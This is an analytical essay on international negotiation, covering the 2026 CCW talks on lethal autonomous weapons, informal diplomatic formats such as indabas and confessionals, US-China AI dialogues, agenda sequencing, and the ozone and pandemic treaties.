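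The change in the first row may be the most important. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, explains why in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally integrated with the weapon. The two might still be "operating together". Modern forces increasingly link sensors, computers and weapons in networks, and the sensor that finds a target may change from day to day. Sari argues that under the new wording, states cannot always tell in advance which parts of such a network make up the autonomous weapon. States that must review new weapons for legality might then have to review equipment that is not a weapon.

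In den Bosch told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase meant the same as the old one and avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is the same, and his example is persuasive. But avoiding those terms helps to explain how In den Bosch got agreement. "Functionally integrated" was precise enough for delegations to disagree about what it covered, and they could all accept "operating together" because it settled less.

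The paragraph was easier to accept because it gives a working definition, which the chair called a "working characterization", and one sub-paragraph leaves governments free to adopt a different understanding later. It was also easier to accept because the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its maker intended. For example, a navy might buy an automatic gun to shoot down missiles, but the gun could also pick out and fire on a crewed aircraft with no one operating it. The definition covers that gun. If the test were purpose, the navy could say that the gun was only for missiles and fell outside the rules. Lawyers can check what the gun can do by examining it, but they have to take much of its purpose on trust.

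The capability test probably suited both the governments that wanted strict rules and those that did not. It gave the first group a wide characterisation that manufacturers could not easily avoid. The second group lost little, because falling within the characterisation does not make a weapon illegal. Russia, which was in the second group, told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm in war.

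### The last evening

On Friday 4 September, the last day of the mandate's final session, In den Bosch called the delegates back into formal session and put paragraph 25 on the screen. According to the United Nations transcript, he then read out a list of understandings on which he said the group had proceeded.

The first problem was that the new phrase about loss of life could be misread as covering only weapons that had already killed someone. The chair recorded that the words "is capable of" applied to everything after them, including the manner of the attack. He also recorded that the group had considered tests based on a system's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. This record will make it harder for a government that wants such a test in 2027 to claim that the question never came up.

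The second was the phrase "specific group of targets". Paragraph 25 treats a system differently if people have chosen such a group themselves, and a careless reading could have excluded many weapons from the definition. According to the chair, the phrase refers to something like a particular formation that the attackers have identified. If they specify only a class of targets, such as any tank of a certain model, and the system works out which objects to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon.

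When the chair had finished reading out the understandings, he asked whether anyone wanted to speak, and nobody disputed them. Reading them into the record let him settle doubts about the wording without changing it, when any change might have prompted demands for others. The understandings are still weaker than text. Lawyers can consult a treaty's negotiating record when its wording is ambiguous, but the September report is not a treaty, and a government can later say that its silence did not mean agreement.

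Turkey then used the same method for itself. Its delegate declined to discuss paragraph 25, but later called the characterisation descriptive and said that Turkey would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations. On Turkey's reading, "must" referred only to obligations that each state already had. This mattered to Turkey because it has not joined the 1977 treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. Turkey also understood that references to control and human judgment did not require constant direct human control, and that the report did not require states to share source code or training data. The delegate restated Turkey's consistent position that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one.

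Such a national statement lets a government protect its position without changing the text. Without it, Turkey might have demanded a qualification in each paragraph it listed, and other delegations would have answered with their own demands. But the statement also weakens the consensus. More than 70 states regarded the elements as a basis for negotiations, while Turkey accepted them on the understanding that they were not.

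The report was still not ready, so the chair proposed to "stop the clock" and asked everyone to come back at 7:30 that evening. When the clock is stopped, the parties pretend the official day has not ended, which lets them continue past a deadline that nobody in the room has the power to extend. The group adopted the report that night, and the official date is 4 September. The next day the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, though more exactly, none of the parties present had objected.

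### The chair's account and Austria's

In den Bosch presented the report to the preparatory committee the following week and called it "a monumental result". He said that it did not reflect any delegation's preferred outcome, and that each had felt it was making hard concessions. The United States delegate said that agreement on a characterisation "has long eluded us", and praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment.

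Austria, which wanted a treaty, congratulated the chair but complained about the final week. Its delegate said that important paragraphs had disappeared and that many changes, some of them fundamental, had been "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute". Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central, and Panama found "very important gaps".

A comparison with the December text supports them. That text asked states to review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon finds and attacks its targets. France listed reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from the final report, and the United States confirmed that the group had not reached consensus on them. The December text also mentioned due regard for ethical considerations, which Panama listed among the omissions. The United States said the group had run out of time. Løvold (2026),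 in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blames those two governments for gradually weakening the text. The two explanations are compatible, since a group runs out of time on the passages that someone keeps objecting to.

The wording on human control also changed. In December the text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates describing the final report spoke of "control and human judgment", which, read literally, no longer requires the control to be human. France read the report as confirming that humans control these systems, while Turkey's statement reflected a more relaxed view.

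Late deletions of this kind are predictable when a rolling text is combined with consensus. At the Law of the Sea conference after 1978, a change to the text needed widespread support in the plenary. In the CCW, every delegation must accept the existing text, so one delegation can get a paragraph removed by refusing to accept it, even if 70 others want it restored. The last day is the best time to refuse. Russia could accept having no report, whereas Austria would have lost three years of work, so Austria had more reason to give way.

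In den Bosch might have protected the text better by asking for objections by a fixed date in the summer, so that other delegations had time to answer them. Delegations would still have had the right to object after that date, but they would have been exposed to criticism for doing so.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue. These recommendations reopened the question of legal force.

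Governments had already taken positions on the group's new mandate in the preparatory committee. Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Russia wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions each year and specialist subgroups, but avoided saying what they should produce. France preferred negotiations but would accept any mandate that could win consensus. Panama suggested that if the new mandate merely resembled the old one, the group should meet for at most five days a year.

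In October seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, released his own draft mandate on 23 October. It also called for a protocol, but allowed until 2028, with 15 days of negotiations each year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes both plans. Schialer gave governments more than three weeks to study his text. Within days, he and the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, began closed consultations on it.

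On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution could not bind the CCW, and its wording was softer than Schialer's, because "an instrument" need not be a treaty. Campaigners counted only 98 states at the Review Conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW has fewer members than the UN, but some of the 163 states had probably voted for talks without having decided whether they wanted a treaty.

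The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. Readers can follow the proposed mandate almost hour by hour in Løvold's account.

| Stage | The task proposed for the group |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate, and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments"; all in brackets |
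| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

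The majority first gave up the protocol but kept the verb "negotiate", then gave up the verb too, along with the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Each concession seemed small enough to accept for the sake of a result, especially at two in the morning. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that the delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind, and some delegates suspected a tactic. Whether or not it was one, such a claim is effective because nobody can persuade a diplomat to accept a word that only the government at home can approve when the meeting ends within hours.

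The conference gave the group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. According to JURIST, the parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including Israel, the United States and Russia.

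Swiss officials called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a legally binding instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed a "significant achievement" but said the glass was either half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

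### What the rolling text achieved

The successive mandates give the Swiss view some support. The parties had already used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, but by 2026 its object had changed. In 2021 the group was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 it was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now it has to produce the instrument. This is progress, though each step has taken about two or three years.

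The most likely reason for the shared wording is the rolling text, a single draft revised often and in view of the delegations, although the longer mandate must have helped too. The group had agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019 without a rolling text, but those were short and general. By September 2026 it had a characterisation, prohibitions, precautions and paragraphs on responsibility. Neither the United States nor Russia had blocked them, so Liu's doubts about consensus proved too pessimistic.

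Liu was right about the treaty. Russia told the preparatory committee that its position on regulation "remains unchanged" and that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. If the talks produce nothing, Russia and the United States can go on developing these weapons under existing law as they interpret it, and that suits them better than the treaty most other governments want. Three years of redrafting did not change that. A chair who wanted to change it would have needed something to offer them, or a way for the other states to proceed without them.

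Austria and its allies still had good reason to accept the weakened report. They gave up paragraphs that bound nobody, and in return the main military powers accepted a description of the weapons, which any later treaty could use. The danger is that later talks will not go beyond the report. When the group meets again in 2027, a delegation that wants to restore the review of modified weapons will have to ask for an addition to wording that everyone has accepted, and Russia or the United States can answer that the group has already discussed it. The phrase "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" allows Austria to raise its proposals again, but it also allows Russia to reopen paragraph 25.

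## Small groups, closed rooms and unofficial talks

Diplomats working on autonomous weapons did much of their bargaining in informal consultations between the official sessions. Nearly every large negotiation has such meetings, where nothing anyone says binds a government. They range from dozens of ministers in one room to two negotiators on a walk.

### Why delegates concede more off the record

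If a delegate offers a concession in the plenary and the other side gives nothing in return, later talks will start from the delegate's weakened position, and opponents at home can attack the government for conceding. In private, the delegate can phrase the same offer as a question, such as whether a testing fund would make incident reporting acceptable, and drop it if the answer is no.

The number of people in the room matters because any of them could leak an offer. Suppose a government would gain 30 points if the other side responded to its offer. If the offer failed, the government would lose 60 points if it became public and nothing if it stayed secret. If p is the chance that the other side responds and L is the chance that a failed offer leaks, the offer is worth making when 30p > 60L(1 − p). If each of n people in the room independently has a 2% chance of leaking a failed offer, then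 L = 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| People in the room | Chance that a failed offer leaks | Chance of success needed to make the offer worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 13% |
| 40 | 55% | 53% |
| Plenary | 100% | 67% |

In a room of four, a delegate can try an idea that will probably fail, but a room of 40 requires nearly as much care as the plenary.

Some evidence from outside diplomacy suggests that a record makes people more cautious. In 1993 most members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, which the Fed then decided to publish with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) that members afterwards voiced less disagreement with the chairman's proposals.

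Privacy also makes it easier to go back on an offer, so the other side can rely less on the offer. Many unofficial meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Brookings applied the rule to the July discussion of AI summits, so readers can learn that some specialists doubted China's interest in catastrophic risk, but not whether any of them knew the government's thinking firsthand.

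The main formats differ in how much they keep private, and from whom.

| Format | Who speaks, and for whom | Who hears | What a speaker can deny later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited group | Senior lawyers and diplomats, for themselves | Those invited | That their government accepted the draft |
| Vienna setting | A few spokespeople, for blocs of states | Other delegates in the room | Very little |
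| Indaba | Ministers and lead negotiators, mostly for their own states | The others taking part | The exact words, since there is no official record |
| Confessional | One delegation at a time, for its government | The chair and a few aides | Almost everything |
| Private talk between negotiators | Two people, sometimes without instructions | Nobody else | That the offer was official |
| Unofficial expert dialogue | Scientists and former officials, for themselves | The participants, and readers of any statement | That a government was involved |

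### The Evensen group

At the Law of the Sea conference, Jens Evensen of Norway invited about 40 senior delegates and lawyers to work on drafts with him during and between sessions. The conference had not asked him to. The members took part as experts rather than as representatives, so they could help write a treaty article without committing their governments to it.

The group worked out much of the wording on the 200-mile economic zone, including who would control the fish and oil. In 1975 the chair of the committee on coastal waters had to write a single text within weeks, and he used much of the group's wording in it.

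About 50 states at the conference had no coast or a poor one, and they complained that the group mostly served coastal states. They had reason to worry, because the convention gave them only a qualified right to share in fish that their neighbours did not catch.

Two years later Evensen led talks on seabed mining that were open to every delegation. They were fairer than his invited group but had less effect, because Engo, the committee's chair, departed from the wording they produced. The effect of an informal group depends heavily on who drafts the text.

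### The Vienna setting

In February 1999 governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, but failed to finish a protocol on trade in living genetically modified organisms. By then they had formed five blocs. The Miami Group of six crop exporters, which included the United States and Canada, wanted few restrictions, while the Like-Minded Group of most developing countries wanted strict ones. The others were the European Union, a Compromise Group that included Japan and Switzerland, and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe.

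When consultations resumed in Vienna that September, Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who presided over the talks, tried a new arrangement in which only the blocs' spokespeople sat at the table and spoke, while other delegates sat behind them and listened. The spokespeople drew coloured balls to decide the speaking order, so nobody could complain that Mayr favoured one side by calling on it first or last.

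These rules reduced more than 100 possible speakers to five, and each bloc had to settle its internal disagreements before it spoke. With so few speakers, a spokesperson could answer the previous point directly instead of reading a prepared speech. The six exporters also had as much speaking time as the far larger developing-country bloc, which made the format attractive to the states most likely to walk out. Because each bloc's members were watching, its spokesperson could not easily make an important concession and explain it afterwards.

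Mayr used the same setting in Montreal in January 2000, and the governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol there before dawn on 29 January. Exporters kept bulk grain shipments out of the strictest procedure. In return, they accepted documents stating that a shipment "may contain" modified organisms. The text also let importers take precautions when the science was uncertain.

The setting was probably not the only cause. European consumers had turned against genetically modified food, and trade talks in Seattle had just collapsed, so ministers were anxious to avoid another failure. The protocol has more than 170 parties, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia are not among them. AI talks could use the same seating plan, but the United States and China would probably each insist on having its own seat.

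### Indabas

"Indaba" is a Zulu word for a meeting where a community's leaders discuss a shared problem. South Africa brought the format to the UN climate conference in Durban in 2011. Ministers met in a large circle and talked about what they needed, instead of going through a draft line by line.

The decisive conversation took place in the plenary hall in the early hours of Sunday 11 December, more than a day after the conference should have ended. The European Union wanted the next climate agreement to be legally binding, and India objected to the wording. Maite Nkoana-Mashabane, the South African minister in the chair, paused the session and told the two sides to resolve the dispute there in the hall. Delegates crowded round the Indian and European ministers. Everyone could see who was holding up the conference, though most people could not hear the offers being made. A Brazilian diplomat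 eventually suggested "an agreed outcome with legal force", which both sides accepted.

Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, used indabas again in Paris in 2015. He asked ministers to state their red lines and propose a solution. When a few countries were stuck on one point, he sent them to work on it and report back, sometimes within the hour. He also convened an open committee of all the parties, where delegations could comment on successive drafts before he put the Paris Agreement to the plenary.

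An indaba with 80 people offers little secrecy. Its main advantage seems to be that ministers have to respond to one another instead of reading out statements, and that someone in the room is senior enough to change a position.

### Confessionals

A chair can also meet delegations one at a time and ask each for its real limits. Officials in the European Union and the World Trade Organization (WTO) call these meetings "confessionals". Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, relied on them in the first half of 2007, after French and Dutch voters had rejected a constitution for the EU. She asked each of the 27 governments to name one or two trusted officials, and her aides consulted them separately. The governments did not see her proposal until a few days before their summit in June.

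The leaders agreed there on a detailed mandate for what became the Lisbon Treaty. Poland won a delay to new voting rules, and Britain secured special terms on fundamental rights. Both had also made public claims about what they could accept, but in a confessional the chair can ask what one government would accept if another made a concession, without revealing that the other might make one.

Merkel's method secured governments' agreement but did not prepare the public. Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 and approved it in a second referendum only after the other governments gave Ireland guarantees.

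### The walk in the woods

In 1982 Paul Nitze was the chief American negotiator in talks with the Soviet Union on medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. The official sessions in Geneva were making no progress. On 16 July he and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the Jura mountains and worked through a package of proposals that Nitze had prepared.

Each side would have 75 missile launchers in Europe. Each Soviet launcher carried three warheads (225 in all), and each American launcher held four single-warhead cruise missiles (300 in all). The United States would give up its planned Pershing II missiles, which worried Moscow because they could reach Soviet territory in minutes, whereas cruise missiles took hours. The two men agreed to call the package a joint exploration, so that neither government would seem to have made the offer.

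Both governments rejected the proposal. Pentagon officials objected that the Soviet Union would keep fast missiles while the United States gave up its own, and President Reagan agreed. Kvitsinsky brought back a refusal from Moscow in September. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, whose country was due to host the Pershings, later complained that nobody had consulted him.

Privacy helped two experienced negotiators find a deal that their official sessions had not produced. But Nitze had gone beyond his instructions, and nobody in Washington had prepared the officials whose missiles he was offering to give up. In 1987 the two governments abolished this whole class of missile, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and Soviet interests changed.

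### Unofficial meetings on AI

Specialists call official diplomacy "Track 1" and meetings of private experts "Track 2". Meetings that mix the two, with officials attending in a personal capacity, are "Track 1.5". American and Chinese experts have held several series of such meetings on AI. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began one on military AI in 2019 and later produced a joint glossary of terms. In 2023 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, as the Financial Times revealed in January 2024.

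The best-known series of unofficial talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading scientists from China and the West, including the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. They first met in England in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September they urged states to set up authorities that could detect and respond to AI incidents, with an international body to coordinate them. In Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

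The scientists could agree on much stronger language than their governments because they did not have to act on it. Their statements show that a simple disagreement between Chinese and Western scientists does not explain an American refusal to accept such limits. Their effect on policy is harder to establish. In September 2026, two years after the Venice meeting, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Its resemblance to what the scientists proposed suggests they may have had some influence, but governments have had hotlines for nuclear crises since 1963 and could have thought of the idea themselves.

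### The official US-China talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

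In Lima that November, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington conceded little, since it had adopted the same policy in 2022, but the statement was still the clearest result of the early contacts, and both governments published it. A second round of the AI talks should have followed, but according to Fudan University, it never got onto the agenda after Trump took office in January 2025.

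Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent, who had become the main American voice on the subject, said the aim was a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The topic was shrewd because neither government had to admit that the other had reason to fear it. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials saw another reason to take part, because they thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese officials can draw the same conclusion and may say less because of it.

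On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. This protected the dialogue from their most bitter technology dispute, but it also removed the subject on which Washington has most to offer. Analysts at Fudan regard chips as the easiest way to verify whether either side is sincere.

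The conversation was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). An established channel gives the AI talks regular meetings and senior officials, which the 2024 series lacked. But it also ties them to trade relations, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

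Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the talks with Trump's public position, since he was telling reporters that he wanted to leave AI alone. Officials in closed talks can explore limits that their president rejects in public, but his public position also gives the other side reason to think he may reject what they bring back.

After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for incidents, but each published its own text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. The American version calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says it will next meet "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "AI Dialogue" and says it will next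 meet "in November 2026". Parallel texts let each side keep its own vocabulary, but they leave no common text to consult if the two governments later disagree about what the channel covers.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter more than the announcement, because a warning is not much use if it reaches the wrong office at night.

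Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, when they also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to consider. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has only one sentence on AI and does not mention the understanding on military decisions that Bessent announced the next day. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how this understanding would work.

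The 2026 talks compare poorly with Lima in 2024, when both governments put the nuclear commitment in writing, so either could quote it back to the other. This time one government described a private conversation, and the other can confirm or disown that description whenever it likes. The two presidents could put what was said in writing when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

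### The people outside the room

The usual objection to closed rooms is that they exclude small states and critics, who then reject the result. This happened at the WTO's 1999 conference in Seattle, where a few dozen delegations negotiated in small, invitation-only "green room" meetings. African ministers, most of whom were left out, announced that they could not join a consensus on a text they had not helped to write. The conference had other serious problems, including street protests and a quarrel over farm subsidies, but after that announcement a deal among the large traders would not have been enough. Ten years later, a small group's climate deal in Copenhagen met similar anger in the plenary.

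Campaign groups made a similar complaint when the Council of Europe moved the drafting of its AI treaty into government-only meetings. Excluded critics may know things that the negotiators do not. They can also tell the public afterwards that the process was unfair, however good the text is.

The argument for letting the United States and China talk alone is that they have most of the relevant computing power. Brookings reports that the UN's scientific panel found the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. A rule that both followed would therefore cover most of the training of advanced models. But an accident could do its worst damage elsewhere. Countries such as Kenya and Indonesia have no place in the incident channel, and neither power has so far promised to pass on warnings to them.

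Meetings open to every country have a different problem. They are fair to those who attend, but a powerful government can still send someone without the authority to make concessions. All 193 UN member states could attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, which followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Some participants in the Brookings discussion called it the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The United States took part at what Brookings calls the working level, sending a White House adviser to speak about adoption and growth.

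The best remedy is to let delegates who cannot speak in a small group listen to it. Mayr did this with his second row of chairs, where any delegate could sit and hear what a spokesperson conceded. Fabius let smaller groups bargain and brought the results back to a committee open to all. Reporting back consults the other delegates, rather than just informing them, only if it includes the proposed wording and comes early enough for them to change it.

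This makes delegates somewhat less candid. By the earlier calculation, a delegate in a room of 40 needs much better odds before making an offer than one in a room of four. It is therefore sensible to test ideas in very small meetings first, then include more people once there is wording to discuss but before anyone treats it as settled.

### From the room into policy

An informal agreement becomes policy only if the participants can speak for the people who decide, or at least know what those people would accept. Nitze and Kvitsinsky met neither condition. The Indian and European ministers in Durban could agree to a phrase on the spot. The scientists in the AI safety dialogues have access to officials in several capitals, but ministers have not promised to follow the red lines the scientists propose.

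There must also be an official text for the result to go into, and someone willing to put it there. The Evensen group's articles on the economic zone reached the conference because a chair needed a draft at the time. Unofficial groups on AI would probably have more influence if, instead of making general appeals to governments, they drafted clauses that a delegation could propose at a particular meeting.

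The people who have to carry out the agreement, and those who could wreck it, need to hear about it before the announcement. In Washington that would include the Pentagon, as Nitze learned, and for AI, the companies whose staff would be the first to notice an incident. Giving the work to an office that will outlast the current leaders also helps. The 2024 talks lapsed within months of a change of president, and no official on either side had a duty to call the next meeting.

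The US-China incident channel has the backing of both presidents, which most informal schemes lack. It still needs an office on each side staffed around the clock, a shared definition of a serious incident, and a test call to check whether it works.

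## The order in which things are settled

Negotiators decide whether to settle the easy issues first, the hard ones first, or all of them together as a package. They also decide whether to write specific duties straight away or to agree on general aims and leave the duties for later. Supporters of international rules on AI worry most about the second decision, because the technology keeps changing while governments work towards specific duties.

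### Easy first, hard first or all together

Suppose a country that exports AI is negotiating with one that imports it. The exporter wants other governments to keep its companies' incident reports confidential. The importer wants the exporter to pay for a large testing fund. The table shows how many points each country gets on an issue if it gets everything it wants. A halfway settlement gives each country half its points.

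| | Exporter | Importer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of reports | 30 | 10 |
| Testing fund | 10 | 30 |

If they take the issues one at a time and split the difference on each, each country gets 20 points. If the importer gives way on confidentiality and the exporter gives way on the fund, each gets 30. Item-by-item bargaining tends to miss this trade because one side has to concede first. Once the importer has given way on confidentiality, the exporter can insist on splitting the difference on the fund, which leaves the exporter with 35 points and the importer with 15. The importer can foresee this, so it will probably refuse to concede first.

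Chairs often begin with the easy issues, because early success gives delegates a reason to keep going. But an issue may be easy only because one side cares little about it, and that side could have traded its agreement for something it values more. An importer that loses only 10 points by agreeing to confidentiality, and does so early, has nothing left to offer when it asks for the fund. A government that is happy with things as they are can also get what it wants from the easy issues and then stop negotiating.

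The Oslo Accords of 1993 followed the easy-first order. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization agreed on limited Palestinian self-rule and left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders to later talks, which they aimed to finish by May 1999. They never resolved any of the four issues. Meanwhile, settlement building and attacks destroyed much of the trust the early steps had created.

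Starting with the hardest issue saves the parties from spending years on the details of a treaty they could never agree on. It also suits a weaker party that fears the others will lose interest later. The drawback is that delegates face their most serious disagreement before they have agreed on anything they would want to preserve.

Experiments mostly favour negotiating issues as a package over settling them one at a time. Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989), in *Negotiation in small groups*, had groups of three people negotiate over three issues, each with five possible settlements. Groups that took the issues in sequence were less likely to reach agreements that benefited everyone than groups that treated them as a package. Groups that took the issues in sequence and decided by majority had the worst results.

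That combination can do harm. Suppose three governments vote separately on three measures. Each measure takes 30 points from a different government and gives 10 points to each of the other two. Every measure passes by two votes to one, and every government finishes 10 points worse off (10 + 10 − 30). If they had voted on the measures as a package, all three would have voted against it.

*The Impact of Consideration of Issues and Motivational Orientation On Group Negotiation* (Weingart, Bennett and Brett, 1993) examined negotiation in groups of four. In the first study, with a sample of 84, groups that considered the issues simultaneously were more likely to agree, and got better outcomes, than groups that considered them one at a time. The second study helps to explain why, since groups that considered the issues simultaneously exchanged more information and understood one another's priorities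 better. But groups with a cooperative attitude overcame the limits of a sequential agenda because their members returned one another's concessions.

However, in an earlier experiment reported in *Group negotiation*, Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman (1988) found no support for the idea that explicit agendas lower a group's profits. Nearly two hundred delegations also cannot keep a hundred articles in mind at once, the way four people can with a few issues. Still, the finding about cooperative groups is useful for AI because it suggests that item-by-item talks do least harm among negotiators who expect their concessions to be returned, and American and Chinese officials have little reason to expect that.

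In real packages, one issue can hold up all the others, a weakness that the experiments hardly test. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986 to 1994), governments had to accept the results on farming, textiles, services and patents as a single whole. This let textile exporters exchange concessions with services exporters, and the talks created the WTO. The WTO's members began the Doha Round in 2001 under the same rule. The talks broke down in 2008, largely over how far developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers. Five years later, the members separated customs procedures, one of the less disputed subjects, from the package and finished an agreement on that alone.

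Most large negotiations discuss issues separately but decide on them together, as the group on autonomous weapons did with its rule that no issue had reached consensus until all of them had. For AI, the obvious package combines safety rules with money and access for developing countries.

### General aims first: the ozone treaties

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves specific duties to later protocols or annexes. The best-known success is the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985. Its parties promised to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange data, but did not commit to cutting production of any chemical.

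The negotiators had tried to include controls in the convention. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, while the European Community wanted to cap the capacity of its factories. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home, so that the other would bear most of the new costs. When they could not agree, they adopted the convention without controls. They also passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a CFC protocol and to hold a conference to adopt it, if possible in 1987.

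That resolution mattered at least as much as the convention because it gave the talks a subject and a date. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1986, experts from governments and industry met at informal workshops to discuss the costs and effects of different controls. Formal talks began that December, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then cut it to half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s, while developing countries got ten extra years.

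The parties then tightened the rules. In London in 1990 they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries switch to other chemicals. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. They could act this quickly because the protocol lets them tighten limits on a chemical already on the list without ratification. They decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a qualified majority, and the new limits bind every party about six months later. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each state has to ratify.

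The same method worked much less well for climate change. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol, which set targets for industrial countries, in 1997. The protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Global emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1992.

The difference lay mainly in the interests involved. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest of them expected to sell the substitutes. Fossil fuels were part of nearly every economy. AI resembles the ozone case in that few companies train the most advanced models. But a chemical company that stopped making CFCs could sell the same customers something else, whereas a laboratory that delays its next model has no substitute to sell. A framework convention on AI would give governments a forum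 for negotiating a protocol without making them want one.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a treaty on pandemics on 20 May 2025 but is still negotiating the part that many of its members care about most, which covers the sharing of pathogens. Countries that detect a dangerous virus are to hand over samples and genetic data quickly and, in return, receive a share of the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop from this material.

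After three years of argument, negotiators agreed on principles in April 2025 and left the details to an annex, according to *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025). One principle was that each participating manufacturer would share a percentage of its production during a pandemic. Slovakia then unexpectedly demanded a committee vote on the finished treaty, which passed 124 to none, with 11 abstentions.

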